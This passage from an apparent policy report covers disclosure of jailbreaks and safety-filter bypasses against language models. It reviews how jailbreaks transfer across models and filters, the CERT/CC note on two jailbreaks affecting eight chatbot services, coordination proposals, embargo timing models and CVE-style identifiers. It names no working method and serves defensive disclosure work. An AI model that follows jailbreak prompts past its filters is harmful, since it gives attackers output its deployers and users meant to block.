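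Finally, different filters may protect the same model. A jailbreak of that model works at every company that runs it, but the harmful answer reaches the user only if the company's filter also misses it. Defences around the same model tend to fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that how easily the undefended model produced the harmful behaviour accounted for 71% of this association. The study could not establish whether sharing a model caused the rest.

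### How far bypasses transfer

Jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others, but far from always. *SoK* (2026) compared jailbreaks across models and found that the most transferable one succeeded about 43% of the time on models it wasn't made for. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected responses from seven downloadable models to nearly 6,000 prompts. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, and only 3.5% of those, or about 18 prompts, drew one from all seven. Most of these prompts were not tested jailbreaks, so a deliberate method would probably transfer more often.

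Models trained in almost the same way can be most vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, prepared 150 small models from 25 sets of training data. The three training runs for each set differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, and every model received the same kind of safety training. When they compared 91 jailbreak templates, the template that worked best against one model also worked best against a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of pairs.

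The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another training run only about 7% less often, or about 8% less often when the training data also differed. A finder's best method may therefore not be the best one against a second product, but it could still work well enough to matter. Commercial products differ more than these models did, so their bypasses may transfer less.

To find a way to predict transfer, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 downloadable models from three families and measured how similarly each pair of models represented ordinary text. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the highly similar pairs, which gives a finder reason to warn a second vendor whose model is similar. They also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs, so dissimilarity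 is not a reason to withhold a warning.

The number of companies involved is a poor guide too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance. A deployer that buys its model and its filter from different companies may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

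Most of this evidence concerns models that refuse requests, not separate filters. For filters, the best evidence of transfer is the shared classifiers and the weakness common to Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. A finder who suspects transfer needs to test the other products to confirm it, but one vendor's safe harbour does not cover testing another vendor's product. It would be more sensible to leave testing of hosted products to their vendors or a coordinator.

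### Two jailbreaks and eight companies

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). The two jailbreaks worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost the same wording. The note lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and the same services except Meta's for the other. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought that their spread across so many services increased the risk of an attack.

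The note, which came out on 25 April, records when CERT/CC contacted each company.

| Company | Date of notice | Days before publication | Statement | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None | Unknown for both jailbreaks |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March | "Not affected" by one, unknown for the other |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None | Unknown for both |
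| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None | Unknown for both |
| Microsoft (for Copilot) | Not listed | – | Not listed | Not listed |

DeepSeek, the only company with a published statement, wrote that its model had made up the internal settings it appeared to reveal. It therefore considered the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the body of the note lists it as affected by both. DeepSeek seems to have disputed the finding's classification as a vulnerability without denying that the jailbreak worked. No company in the note showed that its product had resisted either method.

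The other entries are hard to interpret because the note includes only DeepSeek's statement, although CERT/CC says various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some companies may have replied privately. A deployer reading the note could not tell which services were still vulnerable.

Microsoft is not listed among the companies CERT/CC notified, although Copilot is listed as an affected service. Perhaps CERT/CC reached Microsoft another way, or assumed that telling OpenAI, whose models Copilot used, would be enough. Telling only OpenAI might not have been enough, because Microsoft runs its own filters around those models and could have updated the filters itself.

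CERT/CC also lists no specialist guardrail vendor and no deployer. With advance notice, a guardrail vendor could have blocked both methods for its customers without waiting for the model developers. Instead, guardrail vendors apparently learned of the jailbreaks at the same time as everyone else, from a note that outlined how both worked.

### The cost of each extra recipient

The case for telling fewer people is that any of them might leak the method. If each of *n* parties independently has a 2% chance of leaking it during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

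| Parties that know the method | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |

The 2% figure is invented, and real risks would vary with the length of the embargo and the number of employees who see the report. The risks would not be fully independent, since one stolen mailing-list archive could expose every recipient's copy. The calculation can still help the finder decide whether to tell one more party. Adding a tenth raises the risk from 16.6% to 18.3%, so the finder can ask whether telling that party would protect enough people to justify the added 1.7 percentage points.

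Most deployers don't need the full method, since they can take precautions once they know which product is affected. If three of the ten parties receive the method and the other seven only the warning, the chance that the method leaks falls to about 6%. The few deployers that need to search their logs can ask the vendor to run the search or to share the method in confidence.

Recipients also repair their products at different speeds. One vendor of a hosted product might block a method within a day, another might take three weeks, and the maker of a downloadable filter might publish a new file that half its users never install. Publishing after the first repair exposes customers of the slower vendors, but waiting for the last repair lets the slowest vendor decide when the public finds out. Even a silent repair carries some risk, because an attacker who notices that one product has started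 blocking a certain kind of prompt may try it on the others.

Competition can also discourage vendors from sharing bypasses with each other. Safety vendors often sell security testing or publish tests of their rivals. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Guardrails AI with the guardrails of their employer, Enkrypt AI. Such comparisons are useful to customers, who have few others. But if a vendor learned in confidence of a bypass that works on five products, repaired its own, and then published a test that the other four failed, its rivals would be reluctant to share the next report.

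A confidentiality agreement could prevent this by letting recipients use a report only to protect their own products and customers until the embargo ends. It should still let them tell another affected vendor through the coordinator, which the broad secrecy terms of some bounties forbid.

Vendors are poorly placed to pass reports on, because doing so helps their competitors and admits that their own product failed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A finder could contact every vendor directly, but may not know who they all are, and a finder who works for a rival company would have the same conflict of interest. These problems are the main argument for a neutral coordinator.

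### An appeal panel for disputed reports

Cattell and colleagues' 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, mainly addresses disputes between a finder and one vendor. It works as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a model card, a document that states what its system is for and which limitations it already knows about.
2. The finder submits sample inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the card.
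3. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour falls within the card's scope. It can ask for more data.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential evidence from the vendor.
5. Once a report is accepted, the samples stay on file for automatic tests of later versions, in case the flaw returns.

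Longpre and colleagues report that organisers tried the approach at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, with model cards, a reporting platform and a panel to settle disputes. Such a panel would have been useful to Trendyol, whose report Meta closed as "informative" without publishing an explanation.

The process is less suited to a bypass that works on several products. Cattell and colleagues tie each report to one vendor's card, so a finder whose bypass works on five filters would have to file five reports. The outcomes could differ even if the bypass worked equally well on all five, because the vendors may have promised different things. A small guardrail vendor would hear about the bypass only if the finder thought to contact it. A deployer could receive reports about its whole application if it published its own card, but the process doesn't require a filter vendor to warn its customers.

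### A centre that routes reports

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to deal with flaws that affect several companies. According to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a finder would send it one standard report that identifies the affected system, describes the flaw and gives the steps to reproduce it. The centre would pass the report to the parties that could help, including model developers, hosting services, government agencies and application developers. It would also set the date of public disclosure and consider requests for more time.

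Of these proposals, only this one clearly includes deployers, since many deployers develop applications. But the centre would have to know about them, and Longpre and Appel acknowledge that cataloguing every provider that might benefit from a report is difficult. They also recognise that reporting a transferable flaw before anyone has fixed it can increase the risk.

Subscriptions could solve part of the cataloguing problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a system in which organisations subscribe to tags and receive the reports that carry them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example. By the same logic, Cloudflare could subscribe to "Llama Guard 3", and so could a two-person company that sells a filter based on it.

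An attacker could also sign up, so the centre would have to check who its subscribers were and give most of them only a warning at first. A deployer would need to know which classifier its filter contains. Cloudflare publishes this, but a deployer may have to ask other vendors, who may not answer. Tags based on components would miss bypasses that transfer because of similar training data, unless someone tested the other products.

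### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which its developers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is the closest thing to a working version of such a centre. Its developers first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and 0DIN. Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations, nine offer some route to public disclosure, and three accept anonymous reports. The shortest form has seven fields and the longest has 53. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to. Every other recipient would need that information before agreeing to an embargo.

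Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a finder might spend a day or more filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to investigate. The organisations included several large companies, such as Meta, Google and NVIDIA, that make filters among other products, but no company whose main business is filtering language models. That may be why the resulting design covers model developers in more detail than filter vendors.

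FLARE-AI handles a report in five stages:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.
2. The finder completes at least six fields, and up to 30 if more details are available.
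3. The software turns the answers into a standard file that other computer systems can read, and suggests recipients based on the products named.
4. The finder downloads the file or chooses who should receive it. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
5. If the finder chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. Its staff review the report and may contact other affected companies.

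The last stage matters most for a bypass that works on several products, because it makes someone other than the finder responsible for looking for other affected products. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, told CMU that people who report a flaw in one system don't usually check other vendors and integrators for the same weakness. She said CERT/CC could publish notes and CVE identifiers so that tool vendors, integrators and users learn of a flaw.

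A small guardrail vendor or a deployer would therefore have a reasonable chance of hearing about a bypass, but only if CERT/CC looked further than it appears to have done in VU#667211. At launch, the demonstration could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced only a file and a list of suggested recipients.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

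Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more powerful organisation, which they call a clearinghouse. It would check finders' identities, accept their reports year-round, and grade each jailbreak on a standard scale with the help of outside specialists. It would then notify all affected AI developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Developers could share repairs through it, including examples for training their classifiers. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would pay the finder, help with publication, and release statistics on how quickly developers had fixed each model's flaws.

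Simultaneous notice is fair and prevents any developer from gaining a head start. Developers may find it harder to accept including governments. In June 2026, US officials ordered restrictions on Fable 5 the day after Amazon's chief executive told them about a bypass. After that, developers may hesitate to join a scheme that gives them no time to investigate before it informs officials. The clearinghouse would probably need to agree with governments on what they would do with an early report.

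The proposal is about frontier models, and the "affected labs" it would notify are their developers, not guardrail vendors or deployers. Adding vendors would be a small change, since they could use the shared training examples as developers would. There are too many deployers to send them all the examples, but the clearinghouse could require each vendor to warn its own customers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

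In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, and it is now in operation. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about flaws in frontier models, including jailbreaks; threats from people trying to attack or manipulate the models; and dangerous capabilities.

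Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, recipients may use shared information for nine safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own systems. Advertising is not one of them, so the agreement already contains much of the protection competing filter vendors would need. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. It keeps the scope narrow partly so that members keep taking part.

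The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their models' safety. Outsiders can't judge how much difference this made, because the Forum has not said how many reports members exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish information about how much members use this channel.

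The agreement's obvious weakness is the Forum's limited membership. Of the eight companies whose services appear in VU#667211, five belong to the Forum, while DeepSeek, Mistral AI and the maker of Grok do not. The Forum plans to extend sharing to non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a small guardrail vendor is unlikely to be among the first added. The agreement does not include deployers.

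This could also distort the market for filters. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta make filters as well as models, and the agreement lets them use what they learn to improve their safeguards. An independent vendor that competes with Microsoft's filter would have to find the same jailbreaks itself.

### Who would hear of a bypass?

| Scheme | Status | Would a small guardrail vendor hear? | Would a deployer hear? |
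|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Tried at one event | If the finder reports to it | If it publishes its own card and receives a report |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Proposal | Yes, if the centre knows it is affected | Application developers would, if the centre can identify them |
| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | Demonstration | If the finder selects it or CERT/CC traces the flaw to it | Perhaps, through CERT/CC |
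| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Not under the current proposal | Not before publication |
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | No | No |

No central body is likely to have a complete list of deployers, but vendors of hosted filters know their own customers. The most practical arrangement would be a chain in which the finder reports to the vendor and, if the bypass probably transfers, to a coordinator. The coordinator would give the method to the other affected filter vendors and model developers, and each vendor would send its customers a warning without the method. In Cloudflare's case, Meta or the coordinator would tell Cloudflare, and Cloudflare would tell the companies that use Guardrails.

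Meta can't pass a warning on to everyone who downloaded its classifiers, because it doesn't know who they are. Only a public warning that names the classifier could reach all of them, and some will miss it.

### Objections to a central coordinator

A coordinator that holds dozens of unfixed bypasses is an attractive target. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI to store nothing by default. This protects FLARE-AI but not the inboxes of those who receive the reports. A clearinghouse that hosted training examples would have to store working attacks for as long as developers needed them, and the automatic tests in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would also require a permanent collection of attacks.

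In the earlier illustration, adding a coordinator to ten recipients raises the chance of a leak only slightly, from 18% to 20%. But a leak from the coordinator could expose every vendor's bypasses, while a leak from one vendor usually exposes only the few that affect it. The coordinator should therefore hold the full method only while vendors need it, and leave long-term test collections with the vendors. It could still keep a record of dates and affected products, without the attacks themselves.

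Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, participating developers would fund the bounties and help write the severity scale. This would give them influence over an organisation whose statistics might embarrass them, and they could threaten to leave if its grades were too harsh. Small guardrail vendors would have less influence because they could contribute less. Even without bias, the technical requirements could favour large companies, as Longpre and colleagues warn about FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports.

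Fixed fees that don't depend on the number or severity of findings would reduce this influence, as would preventing funders from dismissing reviewers. Government funding would replace dependence on vendors with dependence on politicians. The US agency CISA sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, so a foreign vendor might not want to tell CERT/CC about its unfixed flaws.

The hardest objection to answer is that none of these bodies could make a vendor fix anything. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers and has personal contacts at others. Even so, developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act on its findings. An adjudication panel can decide that a finder is right, but a vendor that never agreed to the process can ignore the decision.

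A coordinator can disclose the flaw publicly. CERT/CC did this 50 days after its first notices, when six of the seven companies it had contacted had given it no statement to publish. Disclosure puts some pressure on vendors and gives deployers a reason to ask their suppliers about the flaw. It works only if the coordinator can publish without revealing the method to attackers.

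## Does an embargo period make sense for a bypass?

CERT/CC published its note on the two widespread jailbreaks 50 days after it first contacted the companies, close to its usual 45 days. Those who set embargo lengths usually assume that a vendor can finish a repair in the time allowed. When an embargo on a bypass ends with only a partial fix, the wait was worthwhile only if it kept the method from attackers or gave deployers time to prepare.

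### The clocks in use

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days from its first report to fix a flaw. If a vendor releases a fix sooner, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release, so users have time to install the fix. Vendors can get up to 14 extra days if they commit to releasing a fix in that time. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, vendors get only seven days in total.

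CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default embargo of 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a hard change, such as a new technical standard. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule long before anyone sold filters for language models.

The 14-day maximum on open-source security lists is less strict than it looks, because it is meant for distributing a fix rather than developing one. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for two private mailing lists that warn the makers of Linux distributions and similar systems. Openwall encourages finders to contact the software's developers first, so that a fix is ready by the time they write to the list. The distribution makers then have up to 14 days, preferably fewer than seven, to prepare to distribute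 it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the kernel's security team starts counting only when a robust fix exists, then allows up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

MLCommons gives developers notice before it tests their models, but doesn't wait for them to repair anything. When it announced its benchmarking policy, MLCommons said it was balancing notice and a practice test for developers against the need to keep its published results current. For the October 2026 jailbreak benchmark, developers could refuse publication only if their licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. Maple and colleagues report that none did.

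Mindgard, which reported the bypasses of Microsoft's and Meta's filters, gives two deadlines in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The policy first states a 90-day deadline, but its detailed timeline has Mindgard publishing 30 days after its first report. Mindgard can grant extensions of up to 30 days and renew them if the vendor makes progress, so perhaps 30 days is the default and two extensions would make it 90. The policy doesn't explain this, so a vendor that receives a report should ask which deadline applies.

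| Policy | What starts the clock | Usual limit | If no fix exists by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days | Publication, or up to 14 more days if a fix is imminent |
| CERT/CC | Report to CERT/CC | 45 days | Publication, or an extension if the repair is unusually hard |
| Openwall's lists | Message to the list | 14 days | Publication |
| Linux kernel security team | A robust fix | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | The clock has not started |
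| Mindgard | Report to the vendor | 30 or 90 days | Publication, unless Mindgard grants an extension |

If nobody can completely fix a bypass, CERT/CC would normally still publish it after 45 days, while the kernel team's countdown to disclosure might never start.

### Mindgard's test for a fix

Mindgard's policy is the only one in the table with rules for AI flaws. Mindgard accepts repairs that add a filter or change the model's instructions without altering the model itself, but it may decline to count a repair as complete if people can get around it by "simple prompt variation". Blocking only the exact text in the report, the weakest of the four meanings of "fixed", would fail this test, but blocking the reported method might pass, depending on which variations count as simple. Mindgard doesn't define them, so a finder and vendor would do well to agree on a set of test variants before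 work on the repair starts.

Vendors that need to retrain a model can ask for more time if they protect users in the meantime, for example with a filter. This condition is reasonable for a model developer but awkward for a filter vendor, because the filter is what failed. The vendor could lower the filter's threshold or crudely block the reported method while it retrains, though this would cause more false alarms.

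The test determines whether Mindgard closes a case, but the publication date still depends on how much time has passed. Unless it grants an extension, Mindgard could publish guidance on reproducing a bypass while simple variants still work.

### When does secrecy stop paying?

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what the length of an embargo should depend on.

1. Suppose a bypass has no complete fix. If all attackers knew it, they would cause harm *h* a day.
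2. While the bypass is secret, attackers rediscover it at a rate of *r* a day. The chance that they have found it by day *t* is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ, so the expected harm on that day is *h*(1 − e⁻ʳᵗ). This starts at zero and rises towards *h*.
3. Publication tells every attacker at once, but it also lets deployers protect themselves and avert a share *d* of the harm. The harm is then *h*(1 − *d*) a day.
4. Secrecy stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at *t* = ln(1/*d*)/*r*.

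If deployers can avert 30% of the harm and attackers take 60 days on average to rediscover the bypass, secrecy stops being worthwhile after 72 days. If attackers take a week on average, it stops being worthwhile after 8 days.

| Share of harm that deployers can avert | Rediscovery takes 7 days on average | Rediscovery takes 60 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Day 16 | Day 138 |
| 30% | Day 8 | Day 72 |
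| 60% | Day 4 | Day 31 |

The amount of harm, *h*, does not affect when to publish. A partial fix that stops 90% of attacks cuts the harm from both secrecy and publication to a tenth, so it gives the vendor no reason to ask for a longer embargo. A complete fix reduces *h* to zero, and publication then does no harm.

The finder won't know the rediscovery rate, and a wrong guess could add harm. The next table shows how much by comparing several publication dates with the best one, keeping *d* at 30%. The extra harm is measured in days of full harm, each equal to the harm attackers would cause in a day if they all knew the bypass and no deployer had responded.

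| Publication date | Extra harm if rediscovery takes 7 days on average | Extra harm if it takes 60 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.4 days | 20.3 days |
| Day 14 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Day 30 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Day 45 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Day 90 | 22.4 | 0.7 |

A 90-day embargo works well if rediscovery is slow but leads to a very large loss if rediscovery is fast. Of the five dates, day 30 has the smallest worst-case loss, though the numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different date.

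### Early notice without the method

A finder can also warn deployers early and publish the method later. Google Project Zero began a trial of this approach in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire. It withholds all technical details until the deadline. The main aim is to alert companies that build the vendor's software into their own products, which are in much the same position as a company that deploys another firm's filter.

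Public notice reaches deployers that a confidential warning would miss. A universal jailbreak can affect everyone who connects software to the model, and nobody could brief all of them in confidence. *Policy Pulse* asked what a disclosure window would look like when the affected group is "every API consumer".

If early notice lets deployers avert a share *a* of the harm without revealing the method to attackers, the harm under secrecy on day *t* in the model becomes *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − e⁻ʳᵗ). Secrecy then does less harm than publication only until *t* = ln((1 − *a*)/(*d* − *a*))/*r*. If notice alone averts 20% of the harm and full publication averts 30%, the finder should publish the method after 125 days instead of 72, or after 15 days instead of 8. If notice alone lets deployers do everything useful, publishing the method never reduces harm.

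The earlier ladder of detail suggests that a product's name is enough for most precautions, so *a* may often be close to *d*. But the name could encourage attackers to search for the bypass. In this example, notice reduces harm from the start only if it speeds up rediscovery by less than a quarter. The speedup seems likely to be that small for a widely used filter, since attackers already assume it can be bypassed.

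### What the model omits

The model probably overstates the harm of secrecy in one respect, because it assumes that once one attacker rediscovers the bypass, all of them know it. A lone attacker who keeps the method private would usually do less harm than everyone who could read a published account. But the model also leaves out two benefits of publishing. A publication date puts pressure on the vendor, and other vendors can use the published account to test their own filters.

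Comparing average daily harm also assumes that deployers respond immediately. They need time, so publishing a method two days before a complete fix is due would help few of them. Leaks are easier to include in the comparison because they raise the rate at which attackers learn the method. The comparison is not a good guide for harms as severe and irreversible as deaths from a weapon.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody notices when attackers start using the bypass. The vendor of a hosted filter may be able to see this in its traffic. A vendor that always noticed immediately could keep the method secret until the first attack, however long that took, and then warn everyone. The vendor of a downloaded filter has no such signal, so a fixed disclosure date matters more. CERT/CC and Mindgard, like Google Project Zero, act faster when they have evidence of exploitation.

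### How quickly do others find the same flaw?

There is very little evidence of how quickly people rediscover bypasses. Google closed one of Trendyol's reports as a duplicate, so rediscovery probably happens. FAR.AI estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $58, so attackers could probably find one quickly, though not necessarily one that someone else had already found.

The evidence about ordinary software is better, and much of it comes from a debate on oss-security, a public mailing list. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, started the debate in April 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws. He also worried that AI companies train their models on users'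 prompts, which might reveal a secret flaw to other users.

Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should treat these flaws as already public. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, agreed. Tarreau (2026) described leaving unneeded details out of a fix's public description and releasing the fix without an embargo, because while maintainers wait, users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem.

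Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed making this a rule for the kernel. In the discussion, Tarreau reported that duplicates had risen sharply, with up to three reports of the same issue within two days. He wanted an exception for finders whose work nobody else was likely to have repeated, but conceded that most finders wrongly think they qualify. The Linux kernel documentation now tells anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public. It says the finder should still withhold the reproducer (a working demonstration of the bug) and give it to maintainers privately if they ask.

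If two more people typically found a flaw within two days of the first, the average time to rediscovery would be about a day. With *d* at 30%, secrecy would stop being worthwhile after little more than a day. But Tarreau was describing the most extreme case he had seen, and his duplicates came from people reporting flaws, who may search more or less actively than attackers.

Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that developers of DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, were leaning the same way. *Brace for Upgrades*, a May presentation by Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026), warned users of these servers about independent rediscovery. Yet ISC, which makes the DNS server BIND, still develops its fixes in private, according to its *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026). It has started publishing reproduction tests with the fixes,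 because people can mostly discover these tests with a language model anyway.

Others defended embargoes. Peisach (2026) argued on the kernel's mailing list that a bug anyone could find is still hard to spot until somebody draws attention to it. A poster using a company's sales address, ROI AI (2026), claimed to use language models to collect flaws that engineers had carelessly described in public. Bachmeyer suspected that a machine had written some of the company's posts, but the tactic is plausible either way.

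On 29 April, a day after opening the debate, Stanley (2026) relayed other objections from colleagues. They said that new data took about six months to reach public models, much longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo, and that finding a flaw with a model still required time and money. He decided to keep advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

Part of the case against embargoes is workload. Stanley's projects were receiving so many reports that handling them privately led to accidental leaks, while public handling would let more people help. Torvalds admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced him. Tom's Hardware quotes him calling private treatment of AI-detected bugs "a waste of time for everybody involved". There may be fewer bypass reports, and a vendor that receives only a few can keep them secret with less effort.

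Another limit of the comparison with bypasses is that anyone can privately scan open-source code and help repair it, but they can't do this with a hosted filter. The kernel's compromise of publishing the bug and withholding the reproducer also fails when a bypass is in ordinary language, because an accurate description is enough to reproduce it.

The comparison is closer for downloadable classifiers, because attackers can privately search them for bypasses with automated tools and other people can retrain them. The debate therefore supports short embargoes for downloadable classifiers, at least when the finder used a common tool, but it is weak evidence about hosted ones.

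Openwall lets finders who have written an exploit withhold it for 1 to 30 days after they describe the flaw, and suggests basing the delay on how long someone else would take to write the exploit. A bypass finder could estimate this from their own effort. If a public tool found the method overnight, it will probably not stay secret for long, but a method that took an expert 100 hours may stay secret for longer.

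### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic was a contactless chip used in building passes and transport cards, including London's Oyster card. In 2008, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke its security. The chip's maker, NXP, could not patch cards already in use, so operators had to move to a different system.

Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) said it immediately told NXP and the Dutch government about the flaw in confidence. The researchers withheld further details from March and planned to publish their paper in October. In July, NXP asked a court to stop them. According to Out-Law, NXP argued that exploiting the flaw took expertise, but would become easy if attack software and equipment became public.

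The court refused to block publication. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (2008), Schneier quotes the court's view that the damage came from making and selling a chip with shortcomings, not from the article about it. The paper appeared in October, after a delay of about seven months, according to TechRadar's *Oyster card security flaws published* (2008).

Seven months gave operators time to start replacing equipment, but not all of them could finish. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), NXP expected the change to take months for some users and years for others. Waiting for the slowest operator would have meant withholding the details for years. Others may already have known some of those details. SecureIDNews' *Dutch researchers publish Mifare hack* reports the researchers' reply that the chip's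 inner workings were hardly secret because copies had existed since 2004.

The case shows that an embargo can be useful without a patch if the people who depend on the product can use the time to protect themselves. Most deployers of an AI filter would need less time, because they can add a second filter or restrict what an assistant may do without replacing physical equipment. Companies that never update a downloaded classifier are more like the slowest card operators, and no reasonable embargo would be long enough for them.

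### Fixed deadlines, deadlines tied to mitigation, or none

Fixed deadlines have the best record of making vendors act. Before Google Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under the 90-day policy, only 95 of the team's 2,131 flaws had been published without a patch by July 2025. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. A finder who receives only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did, has very little leverage, and a fixed deadline would provide some.

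Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that attackers need substantial further work to turn a typical report into an attack. It also says that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer the ones that need little extra work. A bypass in ordinary language needs little. It is also more likely to lack a complete fix when the deadline arrives, so missed deadlines, which occurred in 95 of 2,131 cases, could become common. A fixed deadline is a strong rule for disclosing that a report exists and how the vendor responded, but a riskier one for disclosing the method.

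Tying the deadline to mitigation avoids publishing a method while the product has no defence against it, but someone has to decide when the mitigation is good enough. A vendor could delay publication indefinitely by never declaring the work finished, and a finder could unreasonably reject every fix that leaves some variant working. A short extension for a specific, dated repair avoids most of these problems and may add little harm. In the model, if rediscovery takes 60 days on average, waiting from day 72 to day 90 adds less than one day of full harm. If rediscovery takes a week, a long wait for a better fix is much harder to justify.

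Some vendors refuse to treat bypasses as vulnerabilities. When a vendor tells Google Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the technical details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. By that logic, a vendor that excludes bypasses from its policy has no claim to an embargo on them. But publishing a working method would still harm the vendor's customers. The finder can publish the refusal at once and decide separately whether to publish the method.

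Keeping a method secret indefinitely makes sense when rediscovery is very unlikely or when deployers would gain nothing from knowing more than the product's name. The clearest candidate is a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, because the harm could be enormous and few deployers would need the exact wording. Even then, the jailbreak's existence need not be secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Anthropic to open a channel for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks like the one it has for cyber risks.

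## Can bypasses be given CVE-style identifiers?

Software security uses CVE identifiers so that people dealing with a public bypass know they are all referring to the same one. In January 2026, the developers of the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free set of rules that web firewalls use to detect attacks, announced that attackers could bypass one of the rules. According to OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026), the flaw had existed since the rule was created and affected every supported version.

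The number connects records kept by different people. OSV's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, links to GitHub's own number for the same flaw and to notices from several Linux distributions, including Debian and Ubuntu. A company can use software to compare its installed versions with those in the record and discover that it runs the faulty rule, even if nobody there has read the announcement. Later it can check which machines have the fix.

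Deployers of downloadable classifiers would benefit most from CVE-style identifiers for bypasses. A scanner that looks for CVE identifiers can't warn them about a bypass that doesn't have one. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard still had millions of downloads a month in September 2026, more than two years after a researcher published a bypass of it.

### The CVE Program's rules

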